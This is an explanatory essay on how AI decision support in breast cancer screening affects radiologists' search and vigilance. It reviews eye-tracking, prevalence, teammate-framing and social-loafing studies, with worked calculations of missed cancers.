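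The Dutch researchers Gommers, Verboom and colleagues measured where radiologists looked when reading mammograms with and without AI, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). Twelve breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without ScreenPoint's Transpara software. The researchers counted a part of the breast as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a point where the reader's gaze had rested. With AI, coverage fell by about a seventh, from 11.1% of the breast to 9.5%. Time spent looking at the area of the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds, while total reading time hardly changed.

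The radiologists had moved their attention from the rest of the breast to the suspicious places, and this improved their reading on average. Their area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although chance could explain either change. These averages combine cancers that the software marked with any that it missed. Looking more at the marked places helps with marked cancers, but an unmarked cancer lies in the part of the breast that the radiologists now examined less.

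The two experiments' findings about the effect of AI on accuracy can therefore both be correct. Gommers and colleagues measured the average result when readers redistributed their search, and Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the software often directed attention to the wrong place. Readers may also keep more of their usual search if the marks appear later. Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists took about as long to reach the lesion with AI as without. In a passage quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, they suggest that radiologists began with their usual search while considering the AI's category for the whole examination, and turned to the marked regions only after pressing a button to display them.

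Marking images does not always narrow a reader's search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports on a pilot study in which software drew boxes around suspicious areas on chest X-rays. Readers reached the lesions sooner and looked at them longer, but they also spent more time on the whole image. Their coverage of the lungs did not shrink, whereas readers in the Dutch experiment had covered less of the breast.

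Even without AI, the Dutch radiologists looked directly at or near only about a ninth of the breast. They saw most of the tissue in their peripheral vision, which they used to decide where to look next. So no reader checks for cancers the AI left unmarked by inspecting every part of the image in detail. With AI, readers may search nearly as much as they do without it but dismiss doubtful spots more readily.

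The Karolinska radiologists' results offer some support for this second kind of miss, since nearly all the flags they dropped when using AI were on images they had placed in the middle category. Suppose a reader notices a faint distortion and can't decide whether it matters. Alone, the reader might recall the woman to be safe. With AI, the reader takes the lack of a mark as evidence that the distortion is harmless. A longer look may not resolve the doubt, because that takes further imaging or a biopsy. For such a cancer, checking whether the AI was right means recalling the woman, which screening readers try not to do without good reason.

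### When the thing to be found is rare

Even without AI, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They did this over nine months, so cancers remained rare in the radiologists' daily caseload. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the paper, reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

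Laboratory experiments can vary how often a target appears while keeping everything else the same. *The message matters*, a laboratory study of computer recommendations in visual search, reviews research in which people looking for a target among similar distractors missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Someone who seldom finds a target may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before reporting one. Either habit saves effort and reduces false alarms in most of life, but in screening it leads readers to miss cancers.

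*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) summarises earlier experiments in which correct computer cues helped people find rare targets and incorrect cues made their search worse. In Kunar's own experiment, participants missed fewer targets when they searched the display before the cues appeared, and false alarms did not increase. This suggests that people search less when cues are shown from the start.

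An AI also changes how rare cancer is in the images a reader sees, because it divides them into marked and unmarked groups. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer, with an AI that has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures are illustrative but plausible; *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports 83.8% sensitivity and 81.8% specificity for one system at a single threshold. The women divide as follows.

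| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the images | 510 | 9,940 | 10,450 |
| AI leaves them unmarked | 90 | 89,460 | 89,550 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

About one in 20 of the marked examinations shows a cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of the unmarked ones. Before the AI divided them, the figure was six in 1,000. If rarity has the effect that Evans and colleagues found, readers will miss more cancers on the unmarked images even if they don't think about how competent the AI is. Some relaxation is also reasonable, since an unmarked image is much less likely to contain a cancer.

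Readers in this programme would meet 110 false prompts for every cancer that the AI missed. When a reader recalls a woman because of a false prompt, further tests soon show that she is healthy. When the reader and the AI both miss a cancer, the reader can learn of the error only if the woman develops symptoms or a later screen finds the tumour. A reader with 4,000 cases a year would see three or four cancers that the AI had missed, and would never hear about some of those that the reader also missed. Daily work therefore gives readers far more reason to doubt the AI's prompts than to doubt it when it marks nothing.

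Experience of this sort cannot explain the result in Nottingham. In that test set, 14 of the 20 examinations that counted as negative for the AI were cancers, so readers who had somehow learned from the set would have become more suspicious of images without a convincing prompt. Their confidence must have come from before the test, perhaps from the software's reputation or from years of screening in which nearly every image was normal.

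### What the lost sensitivity could cost

If the Nottingham rates apply to the 90 cancers that the AI misses, readers would also miss about 26 of them at a 71% detection rate and about 55 at 39%. The difference is 29 cancers among 100,000 women, or nearly 5% of all the cancers present.

A second human reader would catch some of these cancers, but fewer than one might hope if both readers see the same AI output. If the two readers' misses were independent and a cancer counted as found when either reader flagged it, together they would miss about eight of the 90 cancers at the unaided rate and about 33 at the assisted rate. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so both numbers would be higher.

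The AI also helps readers find cancers that it marks. Readers would have to find an extra 29 of the 510 marked cancers to make up for 29 lost ones, which would raise sensitivity in that group by just under six percentage points. A gain of that size is plausible, because sensitivity across all cancers rose by 5.5 points in the Dutch experiment, although that rise was uncertain. A programme could therefore find more cancers overall even if its readers missed some that they would have found without the AI.

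The test-set rates may not hold in practice. Two-thirds of the Nottingham cases were cancers, and the finding by Evans and colleagues suggests that readers would do worse in a clinic, with or without AI. If so, the 71% starting point is too high, and the drop could be larger or smaller than 32 points. Hall quotes an editorial on the Dutch experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers behind the 2013 study, raised the same concern about test sets with many cancers. But readers in a clinic can usually compare the images with earlier mammograms, which may reveal a change that the AI did not mark.

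Software could reduce the work of checking unmarked images by telling readers which ones need a full search. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes research presented at the RSNA conference on software that indicates how reliable its own interpretation is. The researchers reported 93% sensitivity and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of negative results were correct. In the worked example that value is 99.9% because cancer is so rare, so the lower figure probably comes from a sample with many more cancers. In screening, the usefulness of these warnings would depend on how many images carried one. If half of the unmarked images did, readers would save little work and might soon ignore the warnings.

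The AI's misses may also be spread unevenly. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that the software would not have flagged 16 of 115 screen-detected cancers, 12 of them on images from Philips machines. At the common threshold, the software flagged 5.0% of examinations from Philips machines, compared with 23.5% from Siemens machines. Readers at a clinic with Philips machines would see fewer prompts and more unmarked cancers, with no on-screen warning of the difference.

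Readers would also not easily notice if the software became worse. If an update cut the AI's sensitivity from 85% to 70%, the cancers it missed in the worked example would double to 180. A reader with 4,000 cases a year would have about seven cancers that the AI missed, instead of three or four, and some of them would stay hidden for years. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns that even experienced readers might overlook changes in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own population.

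## Whether an AI reader is a teammate or a tool

Readers could miss cancers however they regard the AI, because cancer is rare and checking an unmarked image takes effort. Research on human-AI teams suggests that readers who see the AI as a colleague may also leave part of the work to it, as they might with another radiologist but would not with a tool such as a magnifying glass. Team researchers do not all agree on which AI systems count as colleagues.

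### What team research requires of a teammate

*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, divides interactions between people and technology into co-existence, cooperation and collaboration, in order of increasing interdependence. It reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent collaboration combined with a social bond. Many pairs of human screening readers would not count as teams under this definition, since double reading requires two opinions but not a social bond.

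McNeese gives a less demanding definition in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, which he, O'Neill and others used to choose 76 studies for a 2022 review. A team has two or more members working interdependently towards a common goal, and in a human-AI team at least one of them is an autonomous agent. The agent must have its own role, which a person would otherwise have to fill, and the people on the team must recognise that it has this role. Working interdependently means that members depend on each other's work and succeed or fail together.

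The agent also needs a significant degree of agency, or freedom to act without instructions. The 2022 review set the minimum at level 5 of a ten-level scale of automation. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which people supervised four software agents that identified targets, used levels on either side of that minimum. At level 4, the agent suggests an answer and the person decides. At level 5, the agent enters an answer, which takes effect if the person approves. At level 7, the agent acts by itself, and the person can review and change its decision.

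Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set a higher standard in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, based on how people coordinate with each other. Participants make a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work together and put shared goals before their own short-term aims. They can predict each other's actions and redirect each other when conditions change. They also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair it when it fails. In an army exercise the researchers watched, a commander saw a critical event appear on a shared display and called one of his staff to make sure he had noticed it, because the display did not show who was looking.

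The compact also requires anyone about to drop out to warn the others. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. When it nears its limit, the pilots have to take over late and unprepared. They concluded that no automation that existed or was in prospect at the time could fully enter into such a compact, though some might one day take part as a young child or novice does. Chatbots have since become far better at conversation, but the mammography software in the experiments described so far produces only scores, categories and marks.

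### How screening AI fits the definitions

An AI that replaces the second reader meets the 2022 definition fairly well. It does a reading that a radiologist would otherwise do, and the other readers know that software is doing it. The results depend on both readers, because a cancer that either of them flags can go to arbitration. Nobody approves the software's opinion before it takes effect, so the software works at about level 7.

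An AI reader does much worse by the standard of Klein and colleagues. A radiologist whose flag goes to arbitration can explain what looked wrong, learn that it was a scar from an old biopsy, and read the next scar differently. The software can supply a score and a mark, but it can't answer questions or learn from the correction. It also gives no warning when its performance drops, or when it flags far fewer examinations from one make of machine than from another. The compact would require a human reader who noticed such a pattern in their own work to report it.

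Human second readers are less sociable than this contrast suggests. A radiologist who reads blind doesn't talk to the first reader during the reading either, and most cases never reach arbitration. Colleagues interact outside the reading, at consensus discussions, where they can learn who tends to miss what. Coactive Design, an approach to designing human-robot work described in the research archive CPS-VO, distinguishes interdependent teammates from both remotely operated tools and "independent automatons". The last term suits an AI second reader, because it does a colleague's job but doesn't otherwise behave like a colleague.

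Prompts are closer to an instrument. They work at level 4, since the reader makes every decision, and no programme would employ a person to place the marks. They are also a kind of alarm, and Klein and colleagues warn that an alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early and too often, or too late. The older CAD software gave its prompts too early and too often.

| Use of AI | Does it take over a reader's job? | Approximate level | Closest comparison |
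|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reader | Yes | 7 | A colleague who never comes to meetings |
| AI reads first, human reviews | Yes, subject to approval | 5 | A trainee whose reports need a signature |
| Triage | Yes, for the readings it removes | 7 or higher | A manager who assigns the work |
| Safety net | No | 4 | An alarm |
| Prompts | No | 4 | A measuring instrument |

Triage goes above level 7 when no human reads the low-risk images, because nobody reviews the software's decisions about them. Programmes also combine these uses. In EDITH's triage arm, the AI sets how many experts read an image and then shows them its decision, so it both allocates the experts' work and serves as a tool for doing it.

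### Experiments on the label

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested what leads people to treat a computer as part of a team. Fifty-six students ranked 12 objects, including a flashlight, a mirror and a pistol, by importance for surviving in a desert. They then exchanged views on each object with a computer and ranked the objects again. The computer's ranking was derived from each student's by a fixed rule, so that it differed from every student's ranking by the same amount.

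The researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer", and told the rest that they were individuals working with a green one. Independently of this grouping, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

The shared evaluation had large effects. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The reported statistic for the effect on rankings converts to about 0.9 standard deviations. The team name did not significantly affect any of the seven measures, and its effect on the rankings was about 0.1 standard deviations.

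With 28 students on each side of the comparison, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the team name on conformity. Nass and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that the small sample does not explain why they found no effect. They also do not report whether the final rankings were better or worse than the first ones, so conforming may not have been a mistake. Students who expected a joint evaluation had a practical reason to want agreement.

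Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, tried to change people's view of an AI by describing it differently. They asked 217 people to imagine a working day in recruitment or research. About 150 read about an AI described as either a tool or a teammate, and the others read about a human assistant. Participants then rated the AI on a scale from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate). The average was 28 after the tool description and 31 after the teammate description, so both groups saw the AI mainly as a tool. Allowing for the margin of error, the true effect of the teammate description could be anywhere from a fall of about five points to a rise of about 11.

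The participants' own views of the AI were much more closely related to their other answers. People who saw the AI as more of a teammate reported more team cohesion (a correlation of 0.80) and more trust in it (0.60). The first correlation is so high that the two questionnaires may measure nearly the same thing, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. One is about whether the person has a good relationship with the AI, and the other is about whether the two form a social unit. Seeing the AI as a tool had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01) and only a weak negative correlation with seeing it as a teammate (−0.21), so a person can evidently see it as both.

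*What's in a Name?* (2026) combines a survey with two experiments of this kind. In the survey, 751 American employees who used AI at least weekly rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw it as a teammate credited it with more of a mind, measured as agency (such as planning and pursuing goals) and conscious experience (such as having feelings).

The first experiment told 485 students that a newcomer, either a person or an AI, was joining their team as a "teammate" or as "support". On average, students rated the AI's agency 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support. This difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation, could be due to chance. The label made no difference for human newcomers, whose average rating was 5.87. The students may have had firmer ideas about what a person can do than about what an AI can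 do.

The second experiment, with 505 students, compared the words "teammate" and "tool". Calling the AI a teammate raised ratings of both its agency and its conscious experience. The researchers then split the word's effect on acceptance into a part that worked through perceived agency and a remainder. These had opposite effects on acceptance, and the table gives their sizes in points on the rating scales.

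| Rating of the AI | Effect through perceived agency | Remaining effect of "teammate" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

Calling the AI a teammate seems to have made students slightly less keen on it overall, although the sums leave out any effect that worked through conscious experience. The researchers suggest that the word may have made some students feel threatened. Trust rose a little by the indirect routes. On a seven-point scale, belief in the AI's reliability rose by 0.15 points through agency, and the sense that it cared rose by 0.13 points through conscious experience. The division into routes also rests on an assumption, because the experimenters randomly assigned the words but not the perceptions.

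The clearest benefit of the "teammate" label comes from an experiment that Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta report in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*. In it, 778 people worked online with a commercial language model on an interdependent task in real time. The researchers presented the model to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. Those told it was a teammate trusted it significantly more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. With two groups of that size, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Participants' earlier experience with AI also predicted how they saw the model.

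The label may have worked there because a language model that replies in sentences gives people some reason to think of it as a teammate, whereas Hoffmann's participants had only a description to go on. Mammography software gives readers a number and a coloured mark, which should make the label harder to believe. Radiologists also have more relevant experience than students, and some remember CAD. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, reports that people tend to regard AI as a subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful and motivating than working with a person.

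None of these experiments counted errors that participants would have avoided without the AI. More trust could mean more over-reliance, less under-reliance or both, depending on how often the AI is right and whether people still check it.

### The dispute over design

In 2007 Nass himself, writing with Groom, questioned whether robots could succeed as teammates. They argued that a robot lacks humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find it untrustworthy and reject it from the team. *What's in a Name?* also credits them with the point that AI has no personal needs. A screening radiologist who misses a cancer may lose sleep or face an inquiry, but the software suffers no such consequences, so any responsibility a reader leaves to it must fall on someone else.

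*Hitting the Books*, an extract from Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI*, examines the pitfalls of treating machines as people. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* sets out his objection that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers are distinctively good at. He prefers "tele-bots", for machines that people control. His objection matters in screening because a second reader is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, and software that closely imitated a radiologist would tend to miss the same cancers.

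SF Magazine also quotes Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, on three problems with treating humanlike robots as peers. People misuse the robots out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and form wrong beliefs about what they are for. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, also argues that AI is a tool and rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that it can make decisions by itself.

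Defenders of the word "teammate" mean something weaker by it than critics suppose. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a forum for human factors specialists, one contributor cites the view that a machine can be a teammate in the way an animal can, with its own role in the team but without resembling a person or being in control. A police officer who works with a sniffer dog, for example, depends on the dog's nose but is still responsible for the search. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" for a system that does some of the work itself and also helps people do theirs. Specialists have not settled the matter, and the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

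Critics of calling AI a "teammate" expect different errors. Robert expects people to rely on a supposed teammate for things it cannot do, which would be over-reliance. Groom and Nass expected people to reject it, which among radiologists could mean dismissing correct flags. The lower ratings that students gave to an AI "teammate" fit Groom and Nass's prediction, and the higher trust that Flathmann and colleagues found is at least compatible with Robert's. So a programme that stopped using the word could not be sure which error it was preventing.

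### The teammate hypothesis

Robert's warning about responsibility is close to the hypothesis that screening studies need to test. The hypothesis is that readers share work and responsibility with AI when it has the role of a colleague, but not when it is used as an instrument. Sharing them would make readers search less carefully or feel less answerable for a miss.

An AI's role as a colleague can mean the label people give it, its position in the workflow, or the reader's own belief about it, and these can differ. A vendor may sell prompting software as a "second reader" to a radiologist who regards it as rebranded CAD. A programme may call its AI "decision support" but let its output replace a radiologist's opinion. The experiments also varied different things. The name "blue team" was only a label, while the shared evaluation came closer to a position because it tied the student's result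 to the computer's. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to change the label but measured the reader's belief instead.

Of position, label and belief, position seems most likely to matter in screening, because double reading ties the readers' results together whatever the software is called. The evidence for its effect, however, comes from 56 students doing a desert survival exercise. A label seems to have little effect unless something in the work makes it believable. Belief is the hardest to study, since experimenters can measure it but not assign it. Radiologists whose AI has performed well may come both to trust it and to call it a colleague, in which case the belief would be a result of their reliance and not its cause.

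A test of the hypothesis also needs to rule out the simpler explanation that people copy advice they trust. The cleanest test uses an AI second reader whose opinion stays hidden until the human has finished, because copying then can't explain any drop in the human's performance. If the AI shows prompts while the human is reading, copying and the hypothesised effect could happen at once.

When the NHS readers could see the AI's prompts, they overlooked more of the cancers it had missed. Prompts are the most tool-like way to use AI, so over-reliance does not require the AI to act as a colleague. The hypothesis could still hold if a colleague's role adds to over-reliance. In that case, readers given the same images and the same AI output should miss more cancers when the AI takes a colleague's place than when it serves as a tool. If they miss the same number, the role makes no difference to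 safety, even if readers say they like or trust the AI more as a colleague.

Such a comparison could still mislead, because readers may infer the AI's accuracy from its job title. A programme that lets software replace a radiologist has presumably judged the software good enough, so a reader who learns of the replacement may reasonably conclude that the AI is accurate. If that reader then searches less, the reason may be this estimate of accuracy rather than a sense of shared duty. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same figures for the AI's sensitivity and specificity. The experiment would also need a third group, whose second reader is a human with the same stated accuracy, because readers may relax whenever anyone else will check the image.

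## Effort, responsibility and blame when another reader also checks

Programmes pay for a second reading because two readers should miss fewer cancers than one. The benefit is greatest if each reader searches as carefully as they would alone. Research on social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into shared work, suggests that they may not. The term covers only lost motivation, not poor coordination, such as when people pulling on a rope together pull at different moments.

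### Why a second check can weaken the first

Earlier studies, summarised in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), found that loafing increases when nobody can evaluate individual contributions, when the task seems to matter little, when a partner performs well and when one person's work duplicates another's. Screening matters to the people who do it, but double reading duplicates work by design, and any AI that a programme adopts ought to perform well.

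A reader's contribution is more visible if the service stores each opinion separately, because the service can later find out who passed an image that showed a cancer. That may take years, though, and day to day nobody can tell a careful all-clear from a careless one, because both are nearly always right.

A reader may also expect the other reader to catch whatever they miss. In the earlier example of an AI with 85% sensitivity, someone reading 4,000 cases a year would see only three or four cancers that the AI had missed. If the AI is an independent reader, it flags the other cancers and sends those women to arbitration, whatever the human wrote. So careful searching changes the result for very few women, and the reader can't know which ones.

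Responsibility can seem to shrink in the same way. When both readers pass an image with a visible cancer, either could have prevented the miss, so it is hard to see why the other's presence should excuse them. But people may still feel only half responsible.

Cymek and Manzey found loafing in a 2022 experiment that closely resembled double reading. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see how the first had done. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

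People can also work harder when others are present. Their performance on simple, well-practised tasks tends to improve, and they may compete if everyone can see who contributed what. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which a robot's presence affected performance in much the same way as a person's. A radiologist who knows that the service will compare their flags with the software's might search harder to avoid being outperformed by it.

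Loafing has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of a second reading. Suppose that each reader alone misses 15% of cancers and that their misses are independent. Together they miss about 2%. Loafing would have to raise each reader's miss rate to about 39% before the pair did as badly as one careful reader, since 0.39 × 0.39 is about 0.15. In practice, readers miss some of the same cancers, so less loafing would be enough to cancel the benefit. If the second reader never found anything that the first had missed, the second reading would add nothing, and any loafing by the first reader would make the pair worse than one careful reader.

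### A robot that inspects first

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people also loaf alongside a machine by having 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Only a small square of each picture was sharp at any time, and students moved it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

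One group worked alone. The other checked boards after Panda, an industrial robot arm, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The researchers showed everyone the robot at work beforehand and told the second group to look for defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot could not actually inspect anything, and the researchers had chosen the marks.

Both groups saw the same 320 pictures in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot, Panda, marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students who worked after the robot found 3.3. The averages imply groups of 22 and 20, so the first group found 93 out of 110 and the second 66 out of 100. Results also varied more among the students with the robot, which suggests that some lapsed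 badly and others hardly at all.

The difference is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value fits a one-sided test, which counts only a worse result in the robot group as evidence. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible because Cymek and colleagues predicted the direction and registered the study in advance. However, five defects and 42 students are a small sample for estimating the size of the effect.

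The students with the robot did not seem to be trying less. On average, both groups uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each board. Both sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11, and said afterwards they had put in a lot of effort. The researchers left the last block, where the robot made its mistakes, out of their statistical tests of area and time, though they describe search times as similar in the two groups.

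Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. The researchers compare this with an earlier experiment on an automated assistant, in which people opened the information that would have revealed the assistant's error, but missed the error and afterwards did not know what the information had been. Airline pilots have likewise looked at an autopilot's mode display without realising that the mode was wrong for the flight.

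This kind of inattention may not be social loafing. For three blocks, the students with the robot saw 240 pictures without an unmarked defect, which gave them reason to think that searching the rest of the board was pointless. The students working alone had to find defects by themselves in those blocks, so they had practice before the last one. The rarity of unmarked defects and the lack of practice could therefore have produced the same result even if the marks had come from a program that nobody called a partner.

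The students' answers about responsibility don't support the loafing explanation either. Both groups said they felt responsible for the task, with no significant difference between them. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Cymek and colleagues advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on working with a robot and one on visual inspection.

### From circuit boards to mammograms

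Detection can fall while visible effort hardly changes, and this is the part of the result most likely to carry over to screening. Similarly, when the NHS readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked, their eyes moved almost as much as before. A trial like EDITH plans to record time on task. A large fall in that time would be a warning, but a steady time would not prove that readers were still paying attention.

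The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The participants were students with no experience of inspecting electronics, and nobody would come to harm if they missed a scratch. About a quarter of the boards had a defect, whereas fewer than one screening mammogram in 100 shows a cancer. The robot also never marked a harmless spot, so students had no reason to doubt it until it began missing defects, but mammography software raises false alarms every day.

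These differences could make loafing either weaker or stronger among screening readers. Professional training and concern for patients should make them more careful than students, and frequent false prompts should make them more sceptical. But they read for years rather than 90 minutes. Cymek and colleagues also expect loafing to be weaker in a laboratory than at work, because people in experiments assume that someone will examine what they do.

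This evidence applies most closely to screening in which the AI reads first and a human reviews its marks. It applies much less when the AI replaces the second reader and its opinion stays hidden, as in one arm of EDITH. The human reader then knows only that something else will check the image, and has no marks to follow and no record of the software's success on that image.

A lapse by the human can also matter less than it seems if the machine is good. If the students kept Panda's 91 correct marks, the average human-robot pair found about 94 of the 96 defects, even though its human member did worse than students working alone, who found about 77 (80%).

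Most screening programmes, however, would compare the AI with a second human reader rather than a single reader. A radiologist may already relax because a colleague will read the same image. Replacing that colleague with software makes loafing worse only if radiologists relax more when the other reader is software.

Cymek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which participants filled gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls, once alone and once with either a human or a robot partner. They filled about as many bags, and made about as many mistakes, with a partner as without. Those who worked with the robot tended to report the least effort, but this tendency is weak evidence when the work itself did not change.

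### The same documents from a tool, an employee and an AI employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that compared human and AI authors directly and also varied the AI's role. Of the 1,261 managers in human resources and finance who answered an initial survey, 857 returned for the experiment, and the researchers analysed responses from 813 who passed an attention check.

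Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either ALEX-3, an "AI employee", or Alex, a human. The drafts were identical across the groups.

Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. This result best fits the earlier experiments on the word "teammate", where a label alone had little effect.

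Wiles and colleagues then separated managers by whether their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, as 23% of those surveyed said it did. In companies without such agents, the label again had little effect on accuracy. In companies with them, managers did worse when they believed an AI employee had written the drafts. The table shows the results for these managers. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors.

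| Outcome | With the AI tool | Change with the AI employee | Change with the human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | −7 points | +5 points |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Share of responsibility the manager accepted | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |

The first change was a 16% fall in the F1 score, although the paper describes it as a fall in error-catching. The share of errors found fell by about 19%. Managers also assigned about eight percentage points more of the responsibility to the AI employee than to the AI tool.

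Managers in these companies checked the work of Alex, the human employee, at least as well as the tool's. This suggests that social loafing is not the whole explanation, since a manager can lean on a competent person as easily as on software and should then have checked Alex's work less carefully too. Wiles and colleagues think that an AI employee falls between a tool and a person. Managers regard a tool's draft as their own work and check it, and they know that a person can learn from a mistake or suffer for it. With an AI employee, they may no longer feel that the draft is their own and yet have no one else to hold to account.

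The researchers use a distinction from economics to explain how this could weaken a review. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, and real authority is effective control over it, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who signs off a draft they have barely read keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. The same would be true of a radiologist who confirmed an AI's first reading without searching the image.

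The subgroup result needs more caution than the average. If 23% of the managers whose accuracy the researchers could measure worked in such companies, each label group included only about 55 of them. The label's effect on the F1 score differed between the two kinds of company by 0.084, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.16. The researchers also examined many outcomes, which makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the public registration, lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan, which is not public, may have specified the comparison.

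Companies also decide for themselves whether to put AI on a chart. Those that had done so were larger on average, and their managers held more junior posts. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, and none did. They could not rule out every other difference between the two groups.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier and appeared on their department's chart. Six months in a job suggests that somebody has found the work acceptable. In a company that actually appoints AI agents, a manager might reasonably take this as evidence of quality and so check less.

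Wiles, less charitably, says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that the managers who caught fewer errors and asked for more reviews were "kicking it down the road". But asking was usually the right choice. The experiment rewarded managers who asked for another review after finding fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who asked after finding most of them, and the average manager in these companies found well under half. Managers in the AI employee group also matched their requests to their actual performance better than the tool group did, so they may have known that they had done a poor job.

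In screening, a doubtful reader can similarly leave the decision to arbitration, but only for a spot they have noticed. No service could arbitrate every image that a reader had searched half-heartedly.

The March 2026 version of the paper is marked preliminary. HCAMag describes a July version with a new subtitle, in which the fall in the subgroup is still about 16%. Some summaries omit the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which introduces an article by members of the research team, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors and gives the sample as more than 1,200 managers. A reader of that summary would think the label had affected managers in general, but the average effect was close to zero.

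The experiment suggests that in screening, an AI's formal position could matter more than a temporary label. It does not show that giving AI a formal position makes people careless, because the researchers assigned the labels but did not decide which companies put AI on their organisation charts. A programme that officially replaces its second reader with AI is more like the companies that did. But its readers would normally record their own opinion of an image, whereas the managers were correcting a finished draft.

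### When people keep working alongside AI

Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, found no general tendency to slack off among 28 people who brainstormed and evaluated ideas with help from a language model. The participants worked in seven groups of four in an online chat. Some left the effort to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing and that its effect depends on how people see and use it.

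All seven groups had the chatbot, so the results can't show how hard the same people would have worked without it. Loafing should also be less likely in brainstorming than in screening. Everyone in the chat can see who contributes an idea, and a new idea adds to the chatbot's list, whereas a radiologist most often agrees that an image is normal.

*Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which AI's effect on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed to people and how confident they were in their own knowledge. If confidence matters in screening too, a newly qualified reader and a veteran might respond differently to the same AI partner. But that difference alone would not show loafing, because a less confident reader also has better reasons to take advice.

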